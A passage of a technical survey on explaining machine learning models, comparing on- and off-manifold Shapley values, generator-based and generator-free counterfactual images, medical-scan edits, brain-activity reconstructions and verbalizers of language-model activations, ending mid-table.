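Chen and colleagues conclude that the right version depends on what the explanation is for. If we want to know how a particular model behaves, the explanation should be "true to the model" (off-manifold). If we want to learn about the world and the model is only a tool, it should be "true to the data" (on-manifold). *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still uses these two labels when comparing the versions on US census data.

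Their example for explaining the model is a bank that refuses loans. They trained a model to predict which borrowers would default, ranked each applicant's features by on-manifold and off-manifold Shapley values, and then set the features to their averages one at a time in ranked order, up to ten. The predicted risk fell much more with the off-manifold ranking.

That result was close to guaranteed because, for a linear score with weights $\beta_i$ and average feature values $\mu_i$, the off-manifold credit $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ is exactly how much the score changes when feature $i$ moves to its average and nothing else changes. An applicant may not be able to change one feature alone, since paying off a loan may also reduce savings. Still, the example shows why applicants should care about the features the bank's model uses, since changing a feature that is only correlated with them won't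 affect the decision.

Their example of explaining the data uses measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes, then trained a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from each correlated group and leave out the others. The on-manifold ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to genes that the model had left out.

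However, Chen and colleagues also found more of the genes with off-manifold values when they switched to a type of linear model that spreads its weights across correlated genes. Training that model took seconds, while preparing the on-manifold calculation took six hours. Choosing a more suitable model may therefore be a better way to learn about the world than changing the explanation method.

Frye and colleagues give another reason to link on-manifold values with the data. They show that as a model approaches the true probabilities, its on-manifold values come to depend only on how well each feature predicts the label. Every such model then gets the same explanation, even if the models compute their answers differently.

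### Attempts at a compromise

On-manifold values also require a second model to estimate the unknown features, because few datasets contain enough examples that match a given set of known ones. Frye and colleagues propose either training a generative model, similar to a VAE, to fill in the unknown features, or training a network to predict the original model's output from partial inputs.

In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) find problems with both methods. The generative model can change the features that are supposed to be known, so the result partly describes a different input. The network that uses partial inputs can memorize its training examples. For instance, if every person in a dataset has a unique income, income alone identifies the person and therefore the output. If every feature identifies the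 person this way, all features receive the same credit, regardless of what the model being explained does. Strong limits on the network's flexibility can prevent this.

Yeh and colleagues also show that on-manifold values can be manipulated. They trained an income model that depended on sex, then changed its behavior mainly on unrealistic inputs. The altered model made the same prediction as the original for over 99 percent of test cases, but its on-manifold credit for sex fell by more than half. They attribute the drop to rare combinations of features, which even an exact on-manifold average can include and where the altered model behaves differently.

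Their own solution multiplies the model's output by the probability density $p$ of the input:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\; p(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$$

Here $x'$ is a fixed comparison input that supplies the unknown features. If a combination of features is nearly impossible, $p$ is close to zero, so the model's output for it hardly counts. After the same manipulation, the credit assigned to the feature sex fell only slightly. The paper proves that this is the only formula that satisfies a set of conditions its authors consider reasonable, including resistance to such manipulation.

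The drawback is that the formula explains $f$ multiplied by $p$ instead of $f$ itself. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, illustrate this with two independent, normally distributed features and the model $f(x) = e^{x_1^2/2}$. The density is proportional to $e^{-(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2}$, so

$$f(x)\,p(x) \propto e^{-x_2^2/2}$$

The product depends only on $x_2$, even though the model depends only on $x_1$. A version of the method that averages over many comparison inputs therefore gives $x_1$ no credit.

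An experiment by Yeh and colleagues suggests that this matters for photographs too. They ranked the pixels of 50 photographs in several ways and deleted the highest-ranked ones. Deleting pixels by their own ranking reduced the product of the classifier's output and the density fastest, but an ordinary off-manifold ranking reduced the output alone faster.

Taufiq and colleagues propose ManifoldShap, which sets the known features as Janzing and colleagues recommend and then discards any resulting input outside a region $\mathcal{Z}$ of realistic data:

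$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in \mathcal{Z}\big]$$

The notation $do(X_S = x_S)$ means setting the features $X_S$ to the values $x_S$ instead of observing them. A classifier that separates real inputs from altered ones can supply $\mathcal{Z}$.

Taufiq and colleagues tested a model that returned $x_1$ and did not use $x_2$, a feature that had a correlation of 0.85 with $x_1$. With on-manifold values, $x_2$ received more credit than $x_1$ for over 30 percent of 500 inputs, compared with 4 percent with ManifoldShap and none with off-manifold values. The researchers then altered the model outside a region containing 99.9 percent of the data. After this change, $x_2$ received more credit than $x_1$ for over half the inputs with off-manifold values and about 10 percent with ManifoldShap.

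They also repeated the experiment with the defendants' records, this time making the invented features correlate with race. On-manifold and off-manifold values both ranked an invented feature first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most people and never ranked an invented feature first.

But neither compromise helps in the original two-feature case, where the only realistic inputs are $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. ManifoldShap discards the other two inputs, so $x_2 = 1$ again implies $x_1 = 1$ and each feature gets 0.5. The formula from Yeh and colleagues gives the same result with $(-1, -1)$ as the comparison input. A method that considers only inputs on which the two features are equal cannot identify which one the model uses.

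A few exceptions would change this. If the features disagree in 1 percent of real cases and $\mathcal{Z}$ includes those cases, ManifoldShap gives credits of 1 and 0, while the on-manifold credits are 0.51 and 0.49. In images, however, realistic data fill a tiny part of the space of possible inputs. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that in such settings, restricting the inputs reduces the accuracy of an account of what causes the output the most.

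### Filling in a deleted part of a photograph

A common way to explain an image classifier is to delete part of a photograph and see how much the output changes. As with Shapley values, something has to replace what was deleted. Older methods fill the gap with grey, noise or a blurred copy of the original. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, use a generator instead. If $r$ is the deleted region, they estimate the probability of class $c$ as

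$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\big[p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}, x_r)\big]$$

This is the on-manifold value function with pixels as the features. The generator provides $p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})$, the distribution of the missing pixels given the rest of the image.

Filling removed parts of an image unrealistically can distort an explanation. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, describe a photograph of a freight car that a classifier labelled correctly with a probability of 0.832. When grey replaced much of the background, the probability fell to 0.003, although the car was still there. An explanation based on this drop could exaggerate how much the classifier relies on the background, because the classifier may have been responding to the grey shapes.

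Blurring has the opposite problem, as it can leave too much of the object behind. Agarwal and Nguyen removed the bird from 1,000 photographs in four ways and checked how often a classifier still named the right species:

| What replaced the bird | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blurred copy | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

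The generator removed the bird more thoroughly than blur or grey did. Noise led to even fewer correct answers, but that may be partly because it confused the classifier. The generator's 8.9 percent is too high for guessing among 1,000 classes. The classifier may recognize some species from their surroundings, or the generator may have left traces of the bird.

The generator can also restore what the method is meant to remove. When a patch hid part of the freight car, the generator completed the car, and the classifier's output fell less than it did with a grey patch. The missing part could be inferred from the rest of the car, just as $x_1$ can be inferred from $x_2$. If the classifier relies on exactly the hidden pixels, the explanation will understate their importance, although a supporter of on-manifold explanations would say that they added little because the rest of the picture already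 implied them.

Imperfect generators cause further problems. Chang and colleagues search for the smallest region that preserves the classifier's prediction, so their generator often has to fill in the background around an object. Agarwal and Nguyen tested the same generator on 50 pictures of birds and found that it pasted feathers and beaks into the background. The generator had learned to fill holes using whatever surrounded them, and only the bird was left. They got more realistic pictures by instead deleting the object and having the generator fill in the background.

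Evidence that generated fillings improve explanations is harder to interpret. Chang and colleagues measured how much of the highlighted region fell outside a box around the main object in 1,971 photographs, and their strongest generator did best. But this measure assumes that the classifier relies on the object. If it recognized birds by the branches they sit on, a correct explanation would highlight the branches and score badly. In another test, they deleted pixels in order of importance and counted how many it took to lower the classifier's output. Generated fillings did best again, but the test also used a generator to fill in the deleted pixels.

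### Realism in the definition of fidelity

The dispute over counterfactual images is partly about definitions. According to *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, published in October 2026, a counterfactual $\tilde{x}$ is faithful if it meets three conditions:

- It is a realistic image.
- Realistic images close to it also belong to the new class.
- The change from $x$ to $\tilde{x}$ points in the direction $w$ to which the classifier is locally most sensitive, so that $|\cos(x - \tilde{x}, w)| \approx 1$.

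Altmeyer and colleagues define faithfulness without requiring realism, so if the classifier has learned something absurd, a faithful image should be absurd too. Kelly and colleagues likewise want audits to expose changes that have no medical meaning but still produce a diagnosis.

The first and third conditions can also contradict each other. In the two-feature case, a realistic change has to alter both features equally, so it points along $(1, 1)$. The model $2x_1 - x_2$ is most sensitive in the direction $(2, -1)$, and the cosine between the two directions is

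$$\frac{1 \times 2 + 1 \times (-1)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.32$$

No realistic change can satisfy the third condition for this model. Ordinary image classifiers have the same problem whenever their gradients point towards adversarial noise. Under this definition, the models most in need of an audit may have no faithful counterfactual. In practice, nobody can check the three conditions directly for photographs, so the October paper relies on measurements such as the non-adversarial rate.

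One result in the paper supports including realism. On a hair-colour task, SCE's edits had a non-adversarial rate of 96.5 percent, but many added masks or odd textures to the faces, which would teach a person little about hair. Retraining with SCE's edits removed 23.4 percent of the classifier's errors, compared with 35.5 percent for the paper's own, more realistic edits. On the simple Square dataset, however, SCE's edits removed more errors (90.6 versus 77.0 percent).

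Realistic edits can also reveal flaws. SCE found a planted flaw more reliably with its diffusion model than without it. The October paper's method, which changes one learned visual feature at a time, uncovered a previously unreported shortcut in a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars. The classifier associates a view down receding railway tracks with freight cars, and labels some pictures of empty track "freight car". A generator can draw tracks because they are common in real photographs, but a shortcut based on faint sensor noise would be much harder to find this way. The paper's repair procedure also discards any counterfactual that looks unlike the training data before a person or another classifier reviews it, so the reviewer might never see evidence of such a shortcut.

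### Do the two sides answer different questions?

Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify what the explanation is for. Suppose a hospital scores scans with the model $2x_1 - x_2$, and the two features are equal in every scan it has taken.

If the hospital wants to know how the model behaves in current use, an on-manifold credit of 0.5 for each feature is reasonable. Either feature alone predicts the score perfectly, and no existing scan could show that one matters more.

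If an engineer wants to know what the model computes, the off-manifold credits of 2 and −1 are better. They matter if the hospital buys a new scanner that produces a scan with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. The model scores this scan −1, whereas the model $x_1$ would score it 1. The on-manifold explanation is the same for both models, so an engineer who had only that explanation would have no warning of the difference.

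For a large neural network, though, off-manifold credits are a less reliable guide to what the model computes. Frye and colleagues object that these credits average the network's outputs over many nonsensical inputs, on which it may behave erratically. The average is then little help in predicting how the network would handle data from a new scanner.

Someone who wants to protect the model from attack needs to know the worst an attacker could do. If an attacker can change only $x_2$, raising it by 1 lowers the score of the model $2x_1 - x_2$ by 1 but doesn't change the score of the model $x_1$. Neither kind of average measures the worst case, so an auditor should search for it directly, as researchers do when looking for adversarial examples. An unrealistic image is then a useful result, provided the attacker could submit it.

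The company that supplies a model may also try to mislead the auditor, as in the experiment by Slack and colleagues. The auditor must then check the model's decisions on real people, because testing the model on altered inputs does not reveal those decisions.

Some conflict remains, because "realistic" depends on which data someone has collected. The scan with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$ was off the manifold until the hospital changed its scanner. A generator trained on the old scans would avoid producing that scan, even though the classifier might receive one just like it for the next patient.

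## Can a classifier be explained without a second generative model?

A generator's gaps and biases can't affect an explanation made without one. But the generator is used to keep the search away from adversarial noise, so a method without one needs another way to decide which changes are acceptable.

The search for an edit that changes a classifier's output doesn't itself distinguish a counterfactual explanation from an adversarial example. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) points out that the same optimization problem can produce both kinds of image. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for the two are equivalent. According to Freiesleben, they differ in two ways: a counterfactual should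 be as close to the original as possible, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough, and the classifier must be wrong about an adversarial example. If speckle makes a classifier read a 9 as a 7, the picture is adversarial because it still shows a 9. The search can't check this because it has no access to the correct label of the edited picture.

### Letting a robust classifier decide

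Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, edit pixels directly because they want the classifier itself to determine which changes are meaningful. For a picture $x$ and a target class $t$, they search for

$$x^{(t)} = \arg\max_{z \in [0,1]^d,\; \lVert x - z \rVert_2 \le \epsilon} p_t(z)$$

Among all pictures $z$ within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of the original, this is the one to which the classifier gives the highest probability of the target class.

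With an ordinary classifier, this search produces only high-frequency noise, so Augustin and colleagues use adversarial training. This method repeatedly finds the small change to the input that most increases the classifier's error, then adjusts the weights to withstand it.

To see why this helps, suppose a feature $x_1$ is 1 in every cat picture and −1 in every dog picture, while a noise pattern $n$ is always 0 in real pictures. A classifier that computes $x_1 + 3n$ and one that computes $x_1$ both get every real picture right. For the first, the nearest point where a cat's score reaches zero is $(0.9, -0.3)$, which is 0.32 away, and most of the change is noise. If training requires the classifier to withstand any change of size 0.5, it has to reduce the weight on $n$. With no weight on $n$, the smallest change that flips the label changes only $x_1$.

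Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain the effect more generally. They show that if a classifier is more robust to changes that leave the data manifold than to changes along it, its gradients lie approximately on the manifold. They also find that the gradients of robust classifiers resemble those of generative models. Robust training thus builds something like a generative prior into the classifier. An explanation that reflects this prior can be faithful to the robust classifier, because the prior is part of that classifier, but it may not be faithful to an ordinary classifier trained for the same task.

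On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the edits added pointed ears for cats, wheels for cars and antlers for deer. The version that Augustin and colleagues recommend labelled 93.5 percent of the photographs correctly, compared with 96.2 percent for an ordinary network. The gap was larger on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, where the accuracies were 74.4 and 81.5 percent. When an attacker could change each CIFAR-10 picture by up to 0.5, the recommended version labelled 70.5 percent correctly and the ordinary network 0 percent.

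This version is also trained to give uncertain predictions on a separate set of outlier images, which the researchers have to choose. For CIFAR, they used a large collection of small web images. These images helped less with photographs of house numbers, probably because few of them look like house numbers.

### The distance measure also shapes the picture

The budget depends on how one measures distance. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, compared three versions of

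$$d_p(x, z) = \Big(\sum_i |x_i - z_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

with $p$ equal to 1, 1.5 or 2. Let $w_i$ be the classifier's gradient at pixel $i$. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the most effective small edit for $p > 1$ changes each pixel in proportion to $|w_i|^{1/(p-1)}$. Suppose the gradient at a background pixel is a tenth as large as at a pixel on the bird. With $p = 2$, the background pixel changes a tenth as much as the one on the bird. With $p = 1.5$, it changes only a hundredth as much.

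Boreiko and colleagues prefer to measure the size of an edit with $p = 1.5$. With $p = 2$, the edits altered the whole picture, and with $p = 1$ they gave single pixels extreme colours. Eighteen machine learning researchers found 38.2 percent of the pictures realistic with $p = 1.5$, 33.8 percent with $p = 2$ and 23.5 percent with $p = 1$. The classifier was the same each time, so these differences came from the choice of $p$. A measure that keeps the changes on the object can also hide how much the classifier responds to the background.

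Their edits did reveal that the classifier relied on a feature unrelated to the object. When they edited a picture of a bell pepper towards "granny smith", a type of apple, text-like lines appeared. They checked the 1,300 training photographs of that class and found watermarks on 90, including 53 from the same photo agency. They then added that agency's watermark to test photographs and measured the share of pictures classified as "granny smith" that really showed one. This share fell from 61.1 to 43.8 percent for the robust classifier and from 90.3 to 53.2 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50.

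A flaw found in a robust classifier may therefore also exist in an ordinary one trained on the same photographs. The test with real photographs is needed to confirm that it does.

### Asking the classifier which pictures are likely

ECCCo, a method by Altmeyer and colleagues, doesn't require a robust classifier. It is the generator-free method from the earlier comparison of handwritten digits. It searches for the picture $x'$ that minimizes

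$$L_{\text{clf}}(x', y^+) + \lambda_1 d(x, x') + \lambda_2 E_\theta(x' \mid y^+) + \lambda_3 \Omega(x')$$

The first two terms are the usual ones for reaching the target class $y^+$ and staying close to the original. The third is the *energy*, the negative of the classifier's logit for the target class. A logit is the raw score a classifier computes for a class before converting the scores into probabilities.

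For example, logits of 2 for "7" and −3 for "9" give "7" a probability of 99.3 percent, and so do logits of 10 and 5. The energy is −2 for the first picture and −10 for the second, so ECCCo favors the second, which has the higher logits. The last term, $\Omega$, uses labelled examples to estimate which classes are plausible given the classifier's output, and penalizes pictures with several plausible classes.

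The idea is that a counterfactual should look realistic only if the classifier has learned what realistic data look like. Altmeyer and colleagues tested this on tables of data and on images. The results below are for Californian housing records. Unfaithfulness is a counterfactual's average distance from examples sampled from the classifier, and implausibility is its average distance from real examples. Lower is better for both.

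| Classifier | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| | Search with a VAE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| | Distance only | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Networks also trained to generate data | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| | Search with a VAE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| | Distance only | 1.71 | 0.99 |

For the ordinary networks, the VAE's results were far more plausible but somewhat less faithful than ECCCo's. For the networks that had also learned to generate data, the two methods were about equally faithful, and the gap in plausibility was much smaller. These results fit the idea behind ECCCo. However, the unfaithfulness score relies on examples sampled using the same energy that ECCCo minimizes, which gives ECCCo an advantage.

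It is also unclear how much the energy of an ordinary classifier means. Adding any function $g(x)$ to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{f_y(x) + g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x) + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every class's logit leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged but changes the energy by $-g(x)$. Two classifiers could therefore give identical probabilities for every picture and still receive different explanations from ECCCo. Ordinary training rewards only correct probabilities, so it doesn't directly teach the classifier to give common pictures a lower energy than rare ones. The networks in the lower half of the table did learn this.

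A variant called ECCCo+ restricts the search to the main directions in which the data vary. For the small digit classifier, this lowered implausibility from 0.420 to 0.306 and barely changed unfaithfulness (0.243 to 0.246). But those directions come from the data, so they act as a simple prior. Altmeyer and colleagues note that the restriction leaves out some variation, and that a vulnerable classifier may be particularly sensitive to what is left out.

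*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and van Deursen, 2026) used counterfactuals during training to make a classifier learn plausible explanations. Like adversarial training, this changes the classifier itself. It also made the classifier more robust.

### Reflecting the classifier's features

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, leave the classifier unchanged and work with its features, the numbers $z$ that it computes just before its last layer. The last layer is linear, so the boundary between two classes is a flat surface in the space of features. Their method, Mirror-CFE, treats this boundary as a mirror. If the boundary is $w \cdot z + b = 0$, with $w$ scaled to length 1, then

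$$z_k = z - 2k\,(w \cdot z + b)\,w$$

At $k = 0.5$, the features lie on the boundary, and at $k = 1$ they reach the mirror image of the starting point. If the original picture favours the source class by 2 points, the reflection favours the target class by 2 points. Intermediate values of $k$ produce a gradual transition, which Chowdhury and colleagues show as an animation. (With more than two classes, the other classes also affect the probabilities, so the method has to estimate the reflection numerically.)

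Mirror-CFE uses no generator up to this point, but a person can't view a list of features as an image. It therefore trains a decoder to turn features into pictures, using a discriminator as in a GAN. The decoder is a second generative model, though the method avoids a separate encoder.

A ResNet-50 reduces a colour picture with 150,528 numbers to 2,048 features, so many different pictures can have the same features. The decoder produces one of them, and which one depends on its training. On larger pictures, its output was blurry or artificial until Chowdhury and colleagues also gave it information from the classifier's earlier layers. They used a map of the regions that matter most for the two classes to limit where the picture could change.

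The decoder could also learn to produce the required answer by adding invisible noise. It began doing this when the researchers simply rewarded it for staying close to the original picture, so they replaced this reward with one that keeps distances between pictures roughly in proportion to distances between their features.

Chowdhury and colleagues checked for adversarial changes by blurring each edited picture and running the classifier again. On pictures of blood cells, 99 percent of Mirror-CFE's edits from the point where the classifier's answer first flipped kept the target label after blurring. But a standard adversarial attack also scored 99 percent, so the test couldn't distinguish the two. The researchers themselves describe the first flip in their blood cell example as adversarial, and more recognizable changes appeared only closer to the full reflection.

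They also report that the classifier's confidence in the target class was, on average, within 3 percentage points of the intended value. The decoder's training rewarded this agreement, so the agreement doesn't show that the visible changes are the ones the classifier normally relies on.

### Borrowing pixel values from diseased scans

Real pictures can also supply the content of an edit. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025), for example, compares a misclassified picture with correctly classified ones and modifies the regions that contribute most to the classifier's answer.

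Kelly and colleagues take pixel values from real medical scans. They first use the tool ReX to explain every training scan that the classifier labels diseased. ReX covers different parts of a scan with a fixed masking value, usually 0, and records which combinations of visible parts the classifier still labels diseased. It divides those parts further, repeats the process from several random partitions, and ranks the pixels by their influence. It then reveals pixels in that order until the classifier labels the scan diseased again.

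The resulting pixels are a *sufficient explanation*. A *complete explanation* must also be necessary, which means that masking only those pixels changes the answer. To edit a scan that the classifier labels healthy, the method takes these steps:

1. Find the most similar scan that the classifier labels diseased, and look up its explanation.
2. List the pixel values in that explanation, removing duplicates and sorting the rest.
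3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy scan at the centre of the other scan's explanation, or where a clinician chooses.
4. Move each pixel in the rectangle a step towards the closest value on the list, and run the classifier.
5. If the answer hasn't changed, take larger steps until the edit reaches a distance limit, then try a larger rectangle.
6. Once the answer changes, smooth the outline of the edited area.

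The method transfers only pixel values. For instance, if the list contains 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, a patch of pixels near 0.2 gets brighter. The method doesn't preserve the shape and texture of the other patient's tumour, so it may struggle to show that a classifier relies on those features.

Kelly and colleagues tested two existing classifiers. One detects tumours in brain MRI scans and comes from earlier work on a set of 3,929 slices from 110 patients. The other detects malignant skin lesions in a set of 1,250 photographs. They edited all the test images that the classifiers labelled negative, 560 brain scans and 277 skin photographs, including those where a classifier had missed a disease.

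They compared their method with GANterfactual, which uses a GAN, and MoPaDi, which uses a diffusion model. An edit counted as a success if it changed the classifier's answer and stayed within a distance limit:

$$\text{success}(x, x', t) = \mathbb{1}\big[\mathcal{N}(x) \neq \mathcal{N}(x') \;\wedge\; d(x, x') < t\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the classifier and $t$ is the limit. The distance measures included LPIPS, a perceptual distance computed with a trained network, and a measure based on structural similarity (SSIM).

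With complete explanations, the method succeeded on 85 percent of the brain scans at limits of 0.25 for LPIPS and 0.2 for SSIM, and on 67 percent of the skin photographs at limits of 0.48 and 0.21. It did better than the other methods at strict limits on both datasets. At looser limits on the skin photographs, the GAN, the diffusion model and a simple method that pastes in the other image's explanation succeeded more often, but they changed the pictures much more.

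The GAN changed the classifier's answer for most of the brain scans. But when Kelly and colleagues measured distance by summing pixel differences, all of its edits were over even the loosest limit, which only 1 percent of pairs of original scans exceeded.

### Did each patient get a separate explanation?

The researchers also measured how much the pictures differed from one another before and after editing. The GAN's outputs were far more alike than the originals on both datasets, which suggests that it had learned to turn every patient's image into nearly the same diseased one. Such a picture can't show what would have changed the classifier's prediction for a particular patient. The diffusion model also made the skin photographs more alike, but it made the brain scans less alike. A generator's effect can therefore differ between datasets, which makes it hard to correct for.

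Kelly and colleagues trained both generators with default settings on fairly small datasets, so better-trained ones might do less damage.

Their own method preserved the original variety. This is largely a consequence of making small edits, because for any ordinary distance

$$|d(x', y') - d(x, y)| \le d(x, x') + d(y, y')$$

Small edits to two pictures can't change the distance between them much, so the preserved variety adds little to the finding that the edits were small.

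### Has the confounding gone?

Kelly and colleagues write that their method eliminates "generator-induced confounding effects". This is true in the sense that no generator contributes to the edited picture, but other choices still affect the picture.

The set of reference scans can shape the explanation. The nearest diseased scan determines which values the method can use and, by default, where it uses them. If the set contains no example of a particular kind of tumour, the method can't borrow values from one. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a generator is more demanding because it has to learn the full range of possible images. A user can also trace each borrowed value to a particular scan, which is impossible with a generator.

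The masking value also affects the explanation. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) note that almost every picture ReX creates with its default value is unlike the classifier's training data, and that a set of pixels is sufficient only "against the provided baseline". They applied ReX to 15 classifiers and found that the average sufficient set covered between 5 and 25 percent of the picture. They suggest that this size partly depends on how well a classifier handles masked pictures.

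Masking can change an answer even when the object stays visible, as with the photograph of the freight car. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) shows that some networks seem to respond to the pattern of the mask instead of the visible part of the picture. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give an example in which their classifier detected a tumour in a complete brain scan but answered "healthy" when they masked irrelevant areas, although the tumour was still visible. With such a classifier, ReX might have to include extra pixels to overcome the effect of the mask. If masking pushed the answer towards "tumour" instead, a few meaningless pixels could be sufficient for that answer.

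There is some evidence that a masking value of 0 works reasonably well for brain scans. *3D ReX* (2025) cites earlier work in which ReX's explanations matched tumour outlines drawn by people, although it says the right way to hide part of an image is open to debate. Sridhar and colleagues reduce the bias by fitting a linear correction to the classifier's outputs, which adds another trained component. Filling the hidden areas with realistic content would again require a generative model.

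The distance measure both selects the reference scan and helps define success. An edit succeeded if it was small and changed the classifier's answer, so a standard adversarial attack would probably have beaten every method in the comparison at the strictest limits.

The edits by Kelly and colleagues are unlikely to be adversarial speckle, however. Suppose a classifier multiplies 400 pixels by weights of size 0.01 with random signs and adds the results. An attacker who matches each pixel's change to the sign of its weight can change the total by $400 \times 0.01 = 4$ times the change per pixel. Shifting the whole patch in one direction typically changes the total by only $\sqrt{400} \times 0.01 = 0.2$ times that amount, because most of the effects cancel. The method never uses the classifier's gradient, so it can't match the signs. The edits could still affect the classifier through something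 else that has no medical meaning, such as the hard edge of a rectangle.

An edit that makes the classifier detect a tumour in a healthy brain is adversarial by Freiesleben's definition if the edited scan still shows a healthy brain. If the classifier had missed a real tumour, the same kind of edit would correct its answer. The success rates combine both cases. Both kinds of edit can be useful to an auditor, but an 85 percent success rate doesn't measure how often the edited patch resembles what the classifier relies on when it diagnoses real patients. Kelly and colleagues didn't test a classifier with a known flaw, and they leave to future work whether clinicians find the images useful.

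## Does the same problem arise when reading brains and language models?

Neuroscientists use diffusion models to turn brain scans into pictures of what someone saw, and AI researchers use one language model to describe the internal activity of another. In both fields, the generator can produce a convincing picture or description from very little signal in the measurements. Researchers in these fields can often measure how much the generator contributed, because they know what the person saw or what the model had learned.

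### Convincing pictures from shuffled brain scans

A functional MRI scanner estimates activity in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) describes how a typical system turns these estimates into a picture. A translator, often a linear regression, converts the voxel values into latent features, and a generator turns those features into an image.

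They tested two such systems, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser, which both use diffusion models that generate images from text. On the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which both systems were developed, the output captured the general content of the photographs people had seen. They then switched to Deeprecon, a dataset whose training and test pictures come from different categories. The output still looked realistic, but it was often wrong. Even when someone had looked at a simple geometric shape, the systems produced a realistic picture that looked little like it. An older, simpler method without a diffusion model produced pictures close to the originals on both datasets.

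Part of the problem lies in the translator. A standard linear regression predicts a weighted sum of the examples it learned from:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, y_i$$

Here $x$ is the scan, $y_i$ is the list of latent features for training picture $i$, and the weights $a_i$ depend on the scan. Suppose every training picture shows either an animal, with features $(1, 0, 0)$, or food, with features $(0, 1, 0)$. The third number in any weighted sum of these is always 0. If the person looks at a cross with features $(0, 0, 1)$, the translator can only output a mixture of animal and food, which the generator then draws convincingly. Shirakawa and colleagues call this restriction "output dimension collapse". In their simulations, more varied training data reduced it.

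They also questioned how the developers of StableDiffusionReconstruction had chosen which pictures to show. For each scan, the developers generated five images and kept the one that scored highest on perceptual similarity. Shirakawa and colleagues repeated this after shuffling each voxel's values among the test scans, which destroyed the link between a scan and the picture the person had seen. The results were still convincing.

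Selecting the image that best matches the target brings in information about the right answer. If a random image from the generator resembles the target 20 percent of the time, the best of five will do so 67 percent of the time ($1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$). Brain-Diffuser did not select images this way. The shuffled scans show that hand-picked examples are poor evidence, but they don't show how much a real scan contributes.

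### How much brain data does a picture need?

Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *BrainBits*, measured this by limiting how much of the scan a system could use. They trained a linear map to compress each scan into a short list of numbers, passed only that list to the rest of the system, and varied its length. They compared the results with two reference points:

- For the floor, they replaced the brain data with random numbers and repeated the whole procedure. The resulting pictures reflect only what the system learned about pictures in general.
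- For the ceiling, they gave the generator the latent features of the true picture, as if the translator had worked perfectly.

Brain-Diffuser normally uses about 14,000 voxels. With only 50 numbers instead, it reached 75 to 100 percent of its original performance, depending on how the researchers measured similarity to the true picture. Those 50 numbers had only about 16 independent directions of variation, compared with 2,257 in the scans.

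A high percentage of the original score is easier to reach when the floor is high, as it was for both picture systems tested. For example, if the floor is 0.50, the full system scores 0.60, and the limited system scores 0.57, then the limited system keeps 95 percent of the original score but only 70 percent of the improvement over the floor. The ceiling was also surprisingly low, so a score can be poor because the generator fails to reproduce the photograph even when it receives the right features.

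Fifty well-chosen numbers can still carry plenty of information, such as whether the photograph shows a giraffe or a pizza. The result therefore means that the pictures contain much more detail than the systems read from the brain, not that the systems ignore the brain. Whether this is a fault depends on the goal. If the scan indicates a giraffe, a generator that adds dry grassland will often be right about the photograph, but the grass in the picture doesn't show that the scan contained information about grass.

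### Describing a language model's activations

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and computes a long list of activations for each one at every layer. A *verbalizer* is a second language model that receives some of these activations and describes them or answers questions about them. The model that produced the activations is called the target.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether the verbalizer's answers come from the target. Suppose the target processes a text about the United States, and a researcher asks the verbalizer which currency the country uses. The verbalizer might decode "dollar" from the target's activations. But it might decode only "United States" and supply "dollar" from its own training.

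They compared two verbalization methods with a baseline that saw the input text and the question but no activations. LIT trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations, while Patchscopes inserts an activation into an ordinary model without further training. The table shows the average accuracy on six kinds of factual question:

| Target model | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
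| Llama 3 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

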